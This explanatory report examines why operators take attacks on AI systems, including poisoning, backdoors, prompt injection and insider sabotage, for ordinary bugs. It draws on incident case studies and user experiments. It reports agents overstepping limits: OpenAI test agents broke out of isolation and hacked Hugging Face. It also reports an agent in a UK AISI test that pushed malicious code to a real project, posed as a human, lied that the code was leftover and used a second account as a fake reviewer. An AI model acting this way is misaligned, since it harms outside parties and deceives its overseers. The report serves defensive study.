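# Why operators mistake attacks on AI systems for software bugs, and how this delays detection

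## What is an adversarial AI failure, and why can it look like a bug?

An adversarial AI failure is misbehaviour that someone deliberately causes in an AI system. For example, an outsider might feed a spam filter doctored training examples so that it blocks legitimate mail, or hide instructions in an email that cause an AI office assistant processing it to send a confidential file to a stranger. The people who run these systems see the blocked mail or the misdirected file but not the attacker, and a defect in the code, a bad update or the model's own limits can cause the same symptoms. If they settle on one of those explanations, the attack can continue while they look for something to repair.

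An operator is anyone who runs, supervises or repairs a deployed AI system, including the engineer on call. When the system misbehaves, the operator can consider several explanations that don't involve an attack. A software bug is an unintended defect in code, configuration or infrastructure. An ordinary model error is a wrong output caused by the model's own limits, with no defect in the code and no attacker, such as when an image classifier labels a wolf as a dog. Drift is a decline in performance because the data the system receives have changed since training. For example, a model that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription may become less accurate when customers change their habits, because it was trained on their old habits. An engineer can revert a faulty change or retrain a model that has drifted, while most operators tolerate ordinary model errors up to some rate.

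*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, lists eleven intentional and six unintentional kinds of failure. Intentional failures come from an active adversary who tries to subvert the system. In unintentional failures, the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The unintentional kinds include shifts in the data, images degraded by fog or noise, and testing under unrealistic conditions, but not plain software bugs. An engineer who suspects a bad deployment is therefore considering a cause that the list hardly covers.

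More important for detection, seven of the eleven attacks involve no traditional breach of access. The attacker sends queries or contributes data just as a legitimate user would, so someone looking for a break-in will not find one. Siva Kumar and colleagues also noticed that software developers and lawyers, when shown a machine-learning failure, tended to match it to familiar software attacks such as data theft.

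According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), this catalogue led to a 2020 matrix of security failures and then to a list of failures in AI agents. The matrix became MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act through tools, such as a mail client or a database.

### The main attacks, and what the operator sees

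In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to make a deployed model produce a wrong output, often with changes too slight for a person to notice. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which noise added to an X-ray image changed a model's classification from normal to abnormal. The operator sees a wrong output for an unremarkable input, as with an ordinary model error.

Data poisoning means tampering with training or reference data to change how a model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes poisoning that degrades the whole model from poisoning that changes its predictions on a few chosen cases. After the first kind, a retrained model scores worse than its predecessor. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that takes effect only when the input contains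 a trigger pattern, so a backdoored model may pass every test and then make a few errors that the operator can't explain.

Prompt injection places text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that instructs the system to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter sees a weak candidate with a good score and would naturally conclude that the model judges CVs badly.

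A supply-chain compromise reaches the system through a library, model, dataset or tool it depends on. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Some posed as trading bots and stole credentials. The operator sees the system's behaviour change after an update or installation and suspects a bad release.

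Insider sabotage is deliberate damage by someone with legitimate access, such as an employee who can edit the training code. The 2019 catalogue has no entry for it, and its closest cases involve a trusted party, such as a model provider, who misuses that trust. Vassilev and colleagues do list control of the source code as a possible attacker capability, which could be used to tamper with the random number generator, for example. An employee may have this control as part of the job. The operator sees a real defect in a colleague's code, which differs from a bug only because it was intentional.

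The table lists four symptoms, each with an innocent and a hostile cause. A training run converges when the model's error settles at a low level.

| Symptom | Innocent cause | Hostile cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden fall in accuracy | A failed data job leaves the model with stale inputs | Someone poisoned the data behind the latest retraining |
| Unexpected tool call | The model picks the wrong tool | Text that the agent read contains an attacker's instructions |
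| Training run that fails to converge | Unsuitable settings or a corrupted batch of data | An insider altered the training code |
| Outage or severe slowdown | A surge in traffic or a faulty deployment | An attacker sends queries that consume far more computation than normal ones |

The hostile slowdown in the last row is called an energy-latency attack, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it requires only the ability to send queries to the model. A routine fix for an innocent problem can also give an attacker an opening. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent data because plant readings drift over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which someone imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining, so that the detector later misses the real attack.

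### Why AI systems make the confusion easier

Operators of conventional software also confuse attacks with innocent faults, but a payroll program that pays someone twice has clearly malfunctioned. Operators of a language model expect it to give some bad answers, so they learn little from one and can take weeks to notice even a run of them.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how hard AI failures are to detect and diagnose even when nobody is hiding anything. On 5 August 2025, a routing bug began affecting about 0.8% of requests to one of the company's Claude models. Users complained, but the company could not at first distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after two more bugs had appeared. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing bug affected 16% of that model's requests, and the first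 fix for it came on 4 September. The company's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. One of the later bugs could put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A user might well have taken that for tampering, but the cause was a misconfiguration. How strange a symptom looks is therefore weak evidence of whether an attacker or a bug caused it.

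Variation between runs also makes attacks harder to distinguish from bugs. A language model normally picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable token and so give the same answer every time, but in practice its answers still vary. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to the changing load on the server. The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the arithmetic comes out slightly differently for different batch sizes.

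The effect is large enough to notice. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats of a prompt at temperature zero produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b. Both are small, older models, and a different wording of the same answer counted as a distinct output, so the figures don't show how often a current model's answer would change in substance. Agents also vary in whether they complete a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared ten runs of each agent under identical settings and found that the share of tasks solved differed substantially between runs. Temperature zero never reduced the variance, and sometimes increased it. A live agent's tools may also return different results from one day to the next. To rule that out, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) built ten simulated tools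 that always return the same output for the same input.

Engineers first try to reproduce a suspected bug, but this is much less informative with an AI system. Suppose an agent deletes a record it should have kept, and the engineer repeats the request and gets the right result. The first run may have been an unlucky sample, or the system may have an intermittent bug like the one Anthropic had, where the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Or the agent may have read a web page containing an injected instruction that the attacker has since removed.

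The code need not contain an error either. David C draws the contrast with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form. Databases treat commands and data differently, so a programmer can find the query that mixes them up and repair it. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. Poor design can still make the damage worse, for instance if a model that reads strangers' emails can also use privileged tools, but nothing in the program has malfunctioned. Microsoft similarly says that an attacker with a compromised tool can change an agent's behaviour through the tool's plain-English description, "without touching any binary" (program file). A backdoor acquired in training sits in the model's numerical parameters, so a review of the source code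 will not find it.

An attack can also leave every component working as designed. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on how to report security incidents that involve agents. They write that a bad tool call may come from a malfunction, the wrong choice of tool, wrong arguments or an unsuitable sequence of calls, but also from a working tool used by an agent under prompt injection. Each model in a system may also perform as expected while the incident arises from how the parts interact. Microsoft's security testers met the same difficulty when they attacked deployed agents over twelve months. They introduced misleading material early in a session and then escalated in small steps, none of which was clearly abnormal on its own. Detecting the attack required a view of the whole session, which most of the systems lacked.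 Interactions between working components can also go wrong without an attacker, so finding that every component works doesn't show whether an attack took place.

Monitoring tools do not resolve the ambiguity, because most of them detect change without identifying its cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, call the shifts these tools detect "undifferentiated symptoms". They propose that operators ask which subsystem a shift came from, then which component, and then whether a natural change in the outside world explains it. The causes they consider are software faults, poor data and natural change. They do not include attackers, so operators following the procedure would classify poisoned data as a data-quality problem or a change in customers' behaviour. In a follow-up, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution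 Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) add that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model, since the correct answers often arrive late or never. Vassilev and colleagues, by contrast, exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. They observe that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal general poisoning, because accuracy drops so far. The operator still has to work out that somebody caused the drop.

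### Whether it failed, whether someone caused it, and who

Discussions of AI incidents often fail to separate three questions: whether something failed, whether someone caused the failure on purpose, and who that person was. Operators who mistake an attack for a bug usually recognize the failure, such as a drop in accuracy or a wrong tool call, but not that someone caused it on purpose. Assigning a failure to the wrong cause in this way is usually called misattribution.

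An attack can occur without a failure, because the international standard that Pustozerova and colleagues follow counts even an attempt to damage or misuse a system as an attack. David C suggests that failed tool calls may be the early stages of an attack, since an attacker is likely to need several tries, but a broken integration also produces a string of failed calls. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act depends on whether there was harm, not on whether the system was compromised. A provider may therefore not have to report that an attacker controlled an agent for a week if this caused no harm the Act recognises.

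An operator can recognise an attack without knowing who carried it out. If a CV contains a hidden demand for an interview, someone put it there on purpose, even if the operator can't tell who. Security specialists use "attribution" to mean naming the culprit, while Leest and colleagues use it to mean tracing a shift to a data pipeline, so the two professions may misunderstand each other when they work on the same incident.

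Some cases are hard to classify. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These were intrusions for the owners of those systems and serious failures for the companies that ran the agents, but for the companies they were not adversarial AI failures in the sense defined above unless a person had steered the agents into them.

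## When has an attack been taken for a fault?

Five incidents between 2017 and 2026 give some idea of how people settle on an innocent explanation for an attack and what makes them give it up. One happened in a petrochemical plant and involved no AI. The other four concern the training of AI models at ByteDance, a security test at OpenAI, a software library that many AI applications use, and an AI agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The evidence is indirect, because operators did not log a successful prompt injection or poisoning of a deployed model as a malfunction in any of the five. It also leaves out attacks that operators filed as bugs and never looked at again, since nobody counts those as attacks.

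### The safety system that shut down twice

In June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of Petro Rabigh, a refining and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The plant's Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, are meant to stop a process automatically when conditions become dangerous, but everything seemed to be working normally. E&E News, drawing on interviews and unpublished documents, reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests on site, took the controller to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The plant then restarted.

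The people involved disagree about what happened in June. Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who helped investigate a later shutdown, told a conference in January 2019 that attackers had also caused the June shutdown, and that Schneider had attributed it to a mechanical failure. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) covers his talk and Schneider's reply. Schneider said its staff did not visit the plant in June. By its account, the customer removed the main processors and sent them to a Schneider laboratory in California, and their memory cleared once they lost power. The laboratory could only check whether the hardware worked. It found no fault and sent the processors back.

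In Gutmanis's account, experts named the wrong cause, while in Schneider's, nobody named any cause and the plant restarted without an explanation for the shutdown. An AI team can easily do the same when it closes a ticket because the system works again, without knowing why it stopped.

E&E News supports Gutmanis's account of the site visit, but its account of the finding is closer to Schneider's. Gutmanis joined the investigation only after the August shutdown, so he reconstructed the June events rather than witnessing them. In *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, a review for the US research organisation MITRE, Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) write more cautiously that the plant's main support for the safety system could not at first diagnose the failures as a cybersecurity problem. Both accounts are consistent with this.

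The second shutdown came on the evening of 4 August, according to E&E News, or on 7 August, according to Dark Reading. Attackers were trying to reprogram the controllers with malware that investigators later named Triton. A check of a controller's code failed, and the controller stopped the process, as its designers intended. The engineers in the control room again saw nothing wrong on their screens. This time, engineers searched beyond the safety equipment and found unusual traffic between the company's office network and the plant's workstations. Petro Rabigh called in a team from its part-owner Saudi Aramco, including Gutmanis, and the team found the Triton files. For a while, nobody could rule out a malicious insider.

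Two things had changed since June. According to Gutmanis, the August shutdown involved six controllers, which a defect in one device would not easily explain. Schneider also says that its customer already suspected an attack in August and that a local engineer responded within four hours, whereas the June investigation had only checked whether the controllers worked.

The missed diagnosis gave the attackers about two more months, and Gutmanis says they ran their programs several times in that period. They had been inside the company's network for at least a year before they reached the safety system, according to research that Jeffries and colleagues cite, so the June mistake explains only part of the delay. Gutmanis also listed clues outside the controllers, such as remote logins to engineering workstations from the office network, and traffic from a well-known Windows hacking tool that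 the antivirus software had flagged. Dark Reading does not date these clues, so it's unclear how many a wider search in June would have found.

The June shutdown apparently led nobody to look for an attacker, even though a safety controller is far more predictable than a language model and its shutdowns are rare.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

The closest parallel in AI is also the worst documented. On 19 October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that an intern on the team that develops technology for its commercial business had maliciously interfered with the training of that team's AI models. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university. It added that the interference had not affected its online business, commercial projects or large models. ByteDance had an interest in making the damage look small, but little reason to invent the sabotage.

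The claim that engineers mistook the sabotage for a technical problem has much weaker support. Wu, a reporter at the news site TechNode, relays an account from the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern was a doctoral student who resented how the team allocated resources and put destructive code into models that colleagues shared. According to Jiemian, training became unstable and the results disappointed, but a machine-learning team could not determine why. The best-known detail, that the intern attended meetings about the damage while "pretending to be clueless", comes from social media posts mentioned in Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. ByteDance's statement, as the reporters summarise it, addresses neither the failed search for a cause nor the meetings.

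A message that spread through WeChat groups on 18 October claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this seriously exaggerated but published no figure of its own. The headline of Rogelberg's article states as fact that the intern caused $10 million in damages, but the article itself attributes that sum to the posts.

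The length of the delay is just as uncertain. An insider told Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, that the incident happened at the end of June. If so, between one and two months passed before the dismissal. That period includes the investigation and the decision to dismiss, so the company must have recognised the sabotage somewhat earlier. None of the three reporters explains how the company identified the intern.

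The alleged course of events is plausible. Engineers would normally check the innocent causes of a failed training run before suspecting a colleague, and an intern who sat in their meetings could have learned which causes they had ruled out. ByteDance's confirmation is good evidence that an insider sabotaged AI training, but the long hunt for a bug remains a rumour.

### Test activity at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI also mistook signs of an intrusion for something harmless, though in this case for test activity and not a bug. The company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment it meant to keep isolated. The agents under test exceeded their limits and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had steered the agents into this, but the staff on call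 faced the same kind of problem as in a deliberate attack, because they saw evidence of hacking that they could easily explain as harmless.

The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and some internet access that the company had not allowed | An internal team noted it; OpenAI describes no wider response at the time |
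| 27 June | A security alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage of the internal service that supplies software packages, then an unauthorised user account and altered settings | They opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
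| 7 July | No further sign of trouble that OpenAI reports | They resumed cybersecurity testing after making repairs |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests involving identities and access rights | They investigated and began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | They compared findings with Hugging Face and recognised the intrusion |

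On 27 June, the responders correctly traced the scanning to a test of whether agents could hack. Signs of hacking were expected in such a test, so they gave little warning that the agents had gone beyond it. The mistake was to conclude from the activity's source that it was safe. The passage that records the advice to continue gives no reason for it, so it isn't clear whether the staff weighed the risk and accepted it or saw none.

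By 5 July, responders had evidence that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the package service. They treated this as a security incident rather than a bug, but one confined to that service, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Yet others at the company already knew about the board. An internal team had seen an agent use it in late May, and the responders of 27 June had also identified it.

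OpenAI's staff were still far from the right explanation when they contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI wanted to find out whether the break-in had affected it, and only later learned that its own agents had carried it out. Even the alert of 19 July did not suggest a connection at first. Evidence from Hugging Face changed the diagnosis. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

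Staff recognized the attack 23 days after the June alert, about eight weeks after the first observation in May, and nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. How long the delay was depends on what one thinks staff should have concluded in May or June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* takes the stricter view that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

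The sequence of events is well documented, but almost entirely by OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped the company validate its key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did from 26 June to 13 July, so it can't confirm what a team noticed in May or how staff reached their conclusion on 20 July. Still, OpenAI's account of its staff's decisions is unflattering, which makes it easier to believe.

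### A crash that exposed malware within half an hour

Looking for a bug can also quickly uncover an attack. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use AI models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded compromised versions of it to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, discovered the attack while investigating why his laptop had frozen. Willison (2026), in *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, names him as Callum McMahon.

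McMahon forced the laptop to restart at 11:09 UTC, after about 11,000 Python processes froze it. Four minutes later, he began to investigate with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He later published the transcript as FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), an almost complete record of a wrong diagnosis and how it was corrected. For the other incidents, there are only later descriptions.

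Claude first told McMahon that the encoded commands he had seen were "not malware". It said that programming tools commonly pass code along in that form and that the likely cause was a runaway loop, perhaps in Claude Code itself. McMahon then typed in the opening characters of one command from a photograph of the screen. Claude decoded them, found them consistent with its theory and said the cause was "almost certainly" a stuck Claude Code session. When he asked it to keep going, it gave another innocent explanation, that his code editor had updated itself and failed to clean up its old processes. It advised him to switch off automatic updates and cap the number of processes, and someone in a hurry could have done so without investigating further.

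A search of the installed software disproved the theory by finding the characters from the photograph in a file inside the LiteLLM package. The file ran every time Python started and collected passwords, access keys and other secrets to send to an outside server. Claude identified it as malware at 11:40, 27 minutes into the investigation. McMahon then had a fresh copy of the package downloaded into an isolated environment to check that he was blaming the right software, and reported the package to PyPI.

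An engineer with an ordinary runaway process would also want to know which program had launched it, so this search did not require anyone to suspect an attacker. The bug hunt succeeded because McMahon kept asking where one particular command came from, even after he had two explanations that fitted the general picture. He wrote afterwards that it took "some healthy skepticism to get Claude to look for malice", since he was unlikely to be the first victim of an unreported attack. Operators who ask an AI assistant for a diagnosis may therefore get the same bias toward innocent causes that they might have had themselves. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one session with one assistant, which newer models have since replaced.

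McMahon was also lucky that the malware crashed his laptop. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) attributes the crash to a bug in the malware. It started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, which started another process, until the laptop froze. Without that bug, he would have had no symptom to investigate. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers also released a version, 1.82.7, that lacked the file responsible for the crash. FutureSearch added a warning about that version only at 12:30, after the discovery of 1.82.8.

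The LiteLLM maintainers and PyPI disagree about how long the packages were available. The maintainers say about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, which would mean that PyPI had blocked the packages by about 11:20. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads and 13 user reports. PyPI's figure must be closer to the truth, because McMahon was still able to download the malware at 11:58. That time is also exactly 1 hour and 19 minutes after 10:39, which matches the interval PyPI gives between the upload and the first report.

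Most of the exposure was not caused by the wrong first guess. McMahon spent 27 minutes on the diagnosis, a small part of the total, and PyPI took another 72 minutes to block the packages after the first report. The attack reached AI developers through a tool they depend on, but its visible effect was a frozen laptop. An engineer would have had far less to search for if a compromised library had made a deployed model's answers slightly worse.

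### Attackers who supply the innocent explanation

Some attackers supply the innocent explanation themselves. Jeffries and colleagues note, for example, that the Triton malware posed as the program engineers use to analyse the safety controllers' logs. If the posts about ByteDance are true, the intern did something similar by acting puzzled in meetings. In July 2026, an AI agent publicly defended an innocent explanation against someone who had already found the malicious code.

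The agent was taking part in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by several models to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access open. In ten of the attempts, agents acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project.

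SC Media (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, then warned the project's maintainer that the change would install malware. The agent, posing as a human contributor, altered the code and kept pressing the maintainer to accept it. It claimed that the offending part had been left in by accident from private testing. The agent then posted from a second account it had created, saying that this user had reviewed the change and would find it useful.

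This excuse was clever because it accepted Demir's point that the code should not have been there and explained it as a mistake. Programmers do leave test code in their work, so a reviewer can't dismiss such a claim without checking. The second account made it look as though someone independent had reviewed the change and found no problem.

Demir later told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with AI agents and that their replies had made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude to help analyse it, which confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer also concluded this and closed the proposal for security reasons. Running the code helped Demir much more than further argument about the contributor's intentions would have, because he could observe what the code did but had only the contributor's word for the intentions.

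The false explanation failed, but it was convincing enough to make a careful reviewer hesitate. The only evidence that he hesitated is his own recollection, and he was reviewing code for an open-source project, not operating an AI system. It's also uncertain how far the agent meant to deceive anyone, though its intent made no difference to the effect on the reviewer. AISI has not established when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, or how far it believed that the people were part of a fictional exercise.

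AISI's staff faced a choice much like the one at OpenAI. On the morning of 28 July, their monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They too could have taken this for test activity, since the agents were supposed to be hacking. Within minutes, though, the team began reading through what the agent had done, found the proposed change on a public project and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended all the test runs and isolated the machines. The agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so the correct diagnosis still came up to three days late, but almost all of that delay preceded the alert.

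At OpenAI, by contrast, responders traced the alert of 27 June to a test and let the test continue. The two teams may have responded differently partly because of what they found. Scanning inside a research network might be part of a legitimate test, but trying to plant malicious code in a stranger's project would not be. AISI's staff may also have responded quickly because OpenAI had disclosed its incident on 21 July, a week before AISI's alert. This is a guess, as AISI does not give that reason.

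## How do people explain a failure when nobody has told them it is an attack?

Known incidents leave out attacks that nobody recognised, so they can't show how often people settle for an innocent explanation. In an experiment, researchers stage the attack and can compare participants' conclusions with the true cause. The most detailed experiments took place in mock hospital wards and involved no AI. More recent ones gave people compromised AI assistants, but mainly measured whether they noticed anything wrong. We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which operators of AI systems had to decide whether a failure was an attack or a fault. Any conclusion about operators therefore rests on studies of nurses, physicians, pilots, radiologists and ordinary users of AI tools.

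### Nurses and physicians with hacked equipment

*Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) describes how 20 German intensive care nurses worked a simulated night shift while an attacker falsified their patient monitors. The nurses believed the study was about improving workflows. Each looked after three patients, played by actors. A colleague, a real nurse working with the researchers, looked after three more who existed only on a central screen.

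While the participant was refilling a patient's medication, the first monitor sounded an alarm and showed dangerously low blood pressure. A second monitor did the same about a minute and a half later, then a third, and eventually all six. The actors behaved as if they felt fine. A blood pressure cuff and a stethoscope lay beside the first bed, and any nurse who used them heard a normal reading over a loudspeaker.

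No nurse rejected the monitors' readings during the first three phases, when alarms came from one, two and then three patients. In the last phase, 12 of the 20 nurses did. The colleague's hints started vague and ended with the suggestion that something might be wrong with the monitoring system. At least six of the 12 did not need that last hint, while the other eight nurses all heard it and still did not clearly reject the readings.

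| What the nurse concluded | Nurses | What the nurse did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The readings were correct | 3 | Kept treating the patients for low blood pressure |
| There was a measurement error | 3 | One kept treating, two stopped |
| There was a general technical problem, but the nurse did not reject the readings | 2 | Gave up |
| The readings were wrong | 12 | Stopped treating; ten planned to call technical support and two kept looking for the fault |

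The four nurses who continued treatment gave harmful care because they were trying to raise blood pressure that was already normal. One of the patients was supposed to be an 89-year-old recovering from a heart attack.

Of the 20 nurses, 17 suspected the equipment, but only one was heard to suspect a person, asking the colleague whether somebody was "messing with us". Another wondered whether there had been any maintenance or a notice from the IT department. Willing and colleagues write in their summary that 40% of the participants did not recognise the attack, which implies that the other 60% did. Those 12 nurses recognised that the monitors had failed, but almost all of them called it a technical problem or said nothing about a cause.

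The count of one is uncertain because it includes only what nurses said aloud. The researchers also ended the simulation soon after a nurse rejected the readings, which left little time to wonder about the cause. All the nurses came from one hospital and knew they were in a simulation. The researchers deliberately made the final phase extreme. They acknowledge that a malfunction could in theory produce the same pattern, but consider this very unlikely.

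Calling the attack a technical problem did not harm the patients. Willing and colleagues even consider a call to technical support the ideal response, since only technicians could have stopped the attack. But the technician who took the call would presumably have heard that the monitors were broken and looked for a fault.

Physicians in a smaller experiment also treated their patients successfully without suspecting an attack. *Clinical Cybersecurity Training Through Novel High-Fidelity Simulations* (Dameff, Selzer and colleagues, 2019) describes three simulated emergencies, each handled by a different physician. In the first, a hacked infusion pump delivered several hours' worth of a heart drug in three minutes, and the patient's heart stopped. In the second, a crash victim's insulin pump had released overdoses, so his blood sugar kept falling even after treatment. In the third, an implanted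 defibrillator shocked a conscious patient every minute.

Each physician eventually found the right treatment, but none identified the hacked device as a possible cause of the emergency. The exercise took place at a conference on patient safety and cybersecurity, where people might think of hacking more readily than usual.

It's less clear whether the physicians overlooked the device itself or only the tampering. The correct treatment in the third emergency was to cut the wires between the defibrillator and the heart. A physician who did that must have realised that the device was misfiring, and probably just didn't realise that someone had caused it. In the first emergency, a physician could treat the overdose without asking how the patient had received it. Dameff and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from three participants. The most useful part of their work is the discussion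 afterwards, in which the physicians explained why they had not thought of the device.

### Users of compromised AI tools

The nurses' alarms were hard to miss, but a compromised AI tool may show no obvious sign of trouble. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people each do three of nine everyday and professional tasks with AI agents under attack. In one task, hidden text in a CV made a hiring agent exaggerate the candidate's qualifications. In another, an attacker had altered the description of a ride-booking tool so that the agent added $10 to a competitor's fare. Nobody told the participants about the attacks beforehand, and they answered a questionnaire on whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

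Of the people who saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could also describe what had happened. In another group, an alert interrupted people when the agent's output was suspicious, and 25% noticed something. The paper gives conflicting sizes for these groups, so comparing them is less reliable than the general finding that most people noticed nothing.

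People who notice nothing have no failure to explain, so these low figures are evidence of missed attacks more than of misattributed ones. In the disclaimer group, roughly two-thirds of those who noticed something could not describe the attack, but Li and colleagues do not report whether these participants blamed the model, a bug or themselves. One task suggests how easily they could have blamed the model or a bug. Hidden text in a job advertisement made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. Most readers would probably take this for a language error, and it closely resembles the stray Thai and Chinese characters that a real misconfiguration put into Claude's answers.

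*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of how AI users explain an attack. The researchers asked 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training, to write two short programs with ChatGPT. For eight participants, the researchers had altered the account's saved instructions so that ChatGPT wrote insecure code. For the other 13, a malicious browser extension replaced the code whenever they pressed the copy button, so what they pasted differed from what they saw in the chat.

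Seventeen of the 21 participants submitted programs with both planted security flaws. Only two reported anything odd. One noticed that the browser had marked the ChatGPT site as not secure, but submitted the flawed code anyway. The other saw the wrong text appear on pasting and thought it was something the previous participant had copied.

This is a clear example of an innocent explanation for a real attack on an AI tool, though it comes from only one person. The guess was sensible, because earlier participants had worked on the same tasks and their text could well have remained on the shared laboratory computer's clipboard. The participant still submitted clean code, so the wrong explanation did no harm in the experiment. Outside a laboratory, someone who believed it would have no reason to remove the extension.

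One participant in an earlier pilot, which used a cruder version of the extension, noticed that the browser marked the site as insecure even though its security certificate was valid. They then copied the same code with the button and by hand, ran both copies through a comparison tool, and found that they differed. They concluded that an extension had hijacked the copy button. Another pilot participant also noticed that the button copied different, insecure code. Both saw something that most people in the main experiment did not, but this may be due to the cruder software as much as to the people themselves.

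Ryu and colleagues surveyed the 21 main participants after the tasks. Seventeen said they had definitely or probably considered that ChatGPT's code might contain errors, but 13 said they had rarely or never considered that it might be malicious.

Those who had thought about malice also missed fewer of the planted flaws. The correlation was −0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation between thinking about ordinary errors and missing flaws was close to zero (−0.07). If this result held up, it would mean that expecting mistakes gives little protection against attacks. But the −0.44 figure is one of nine correlations from 21 people, and it falls just short of statistical significance on a second standard test. People also answered after the tasks, so noticing something strange may have influenced what they remembered thinking.

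One other experiment asked people to explain what they had seen, although nobody in it was defending an AI system. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people used shopping websites to which researchers had added manipulative features, such as pop-ups and offers of protection plans. Before revealing this, the researchers asked why the sites had so many of these features. Twenty-five people thought the websites had put them there, because shopping sites normally look like that. Since shops also manipulate customers on purpose, the participants were not choosing between malice and accident, but they did attribute an outsider's tampering to the system's usual behaviour. Users of language models may explain odd answers the same way.

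### What happens when people expect an attack

Two experiments suggest that warning people of a possible attack does not by itself solve the problem. In the first, reported in *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), 30 airline pilots flew a simulator while false radio signals interfered with three of the aircraft's systems. No AI was involved. The pilots knew that the study concerned cyber attacks, but not what the attacks would be or when they would come. The results therefore show how people respond to an attack, but not what cause they would have guessed without the warning.

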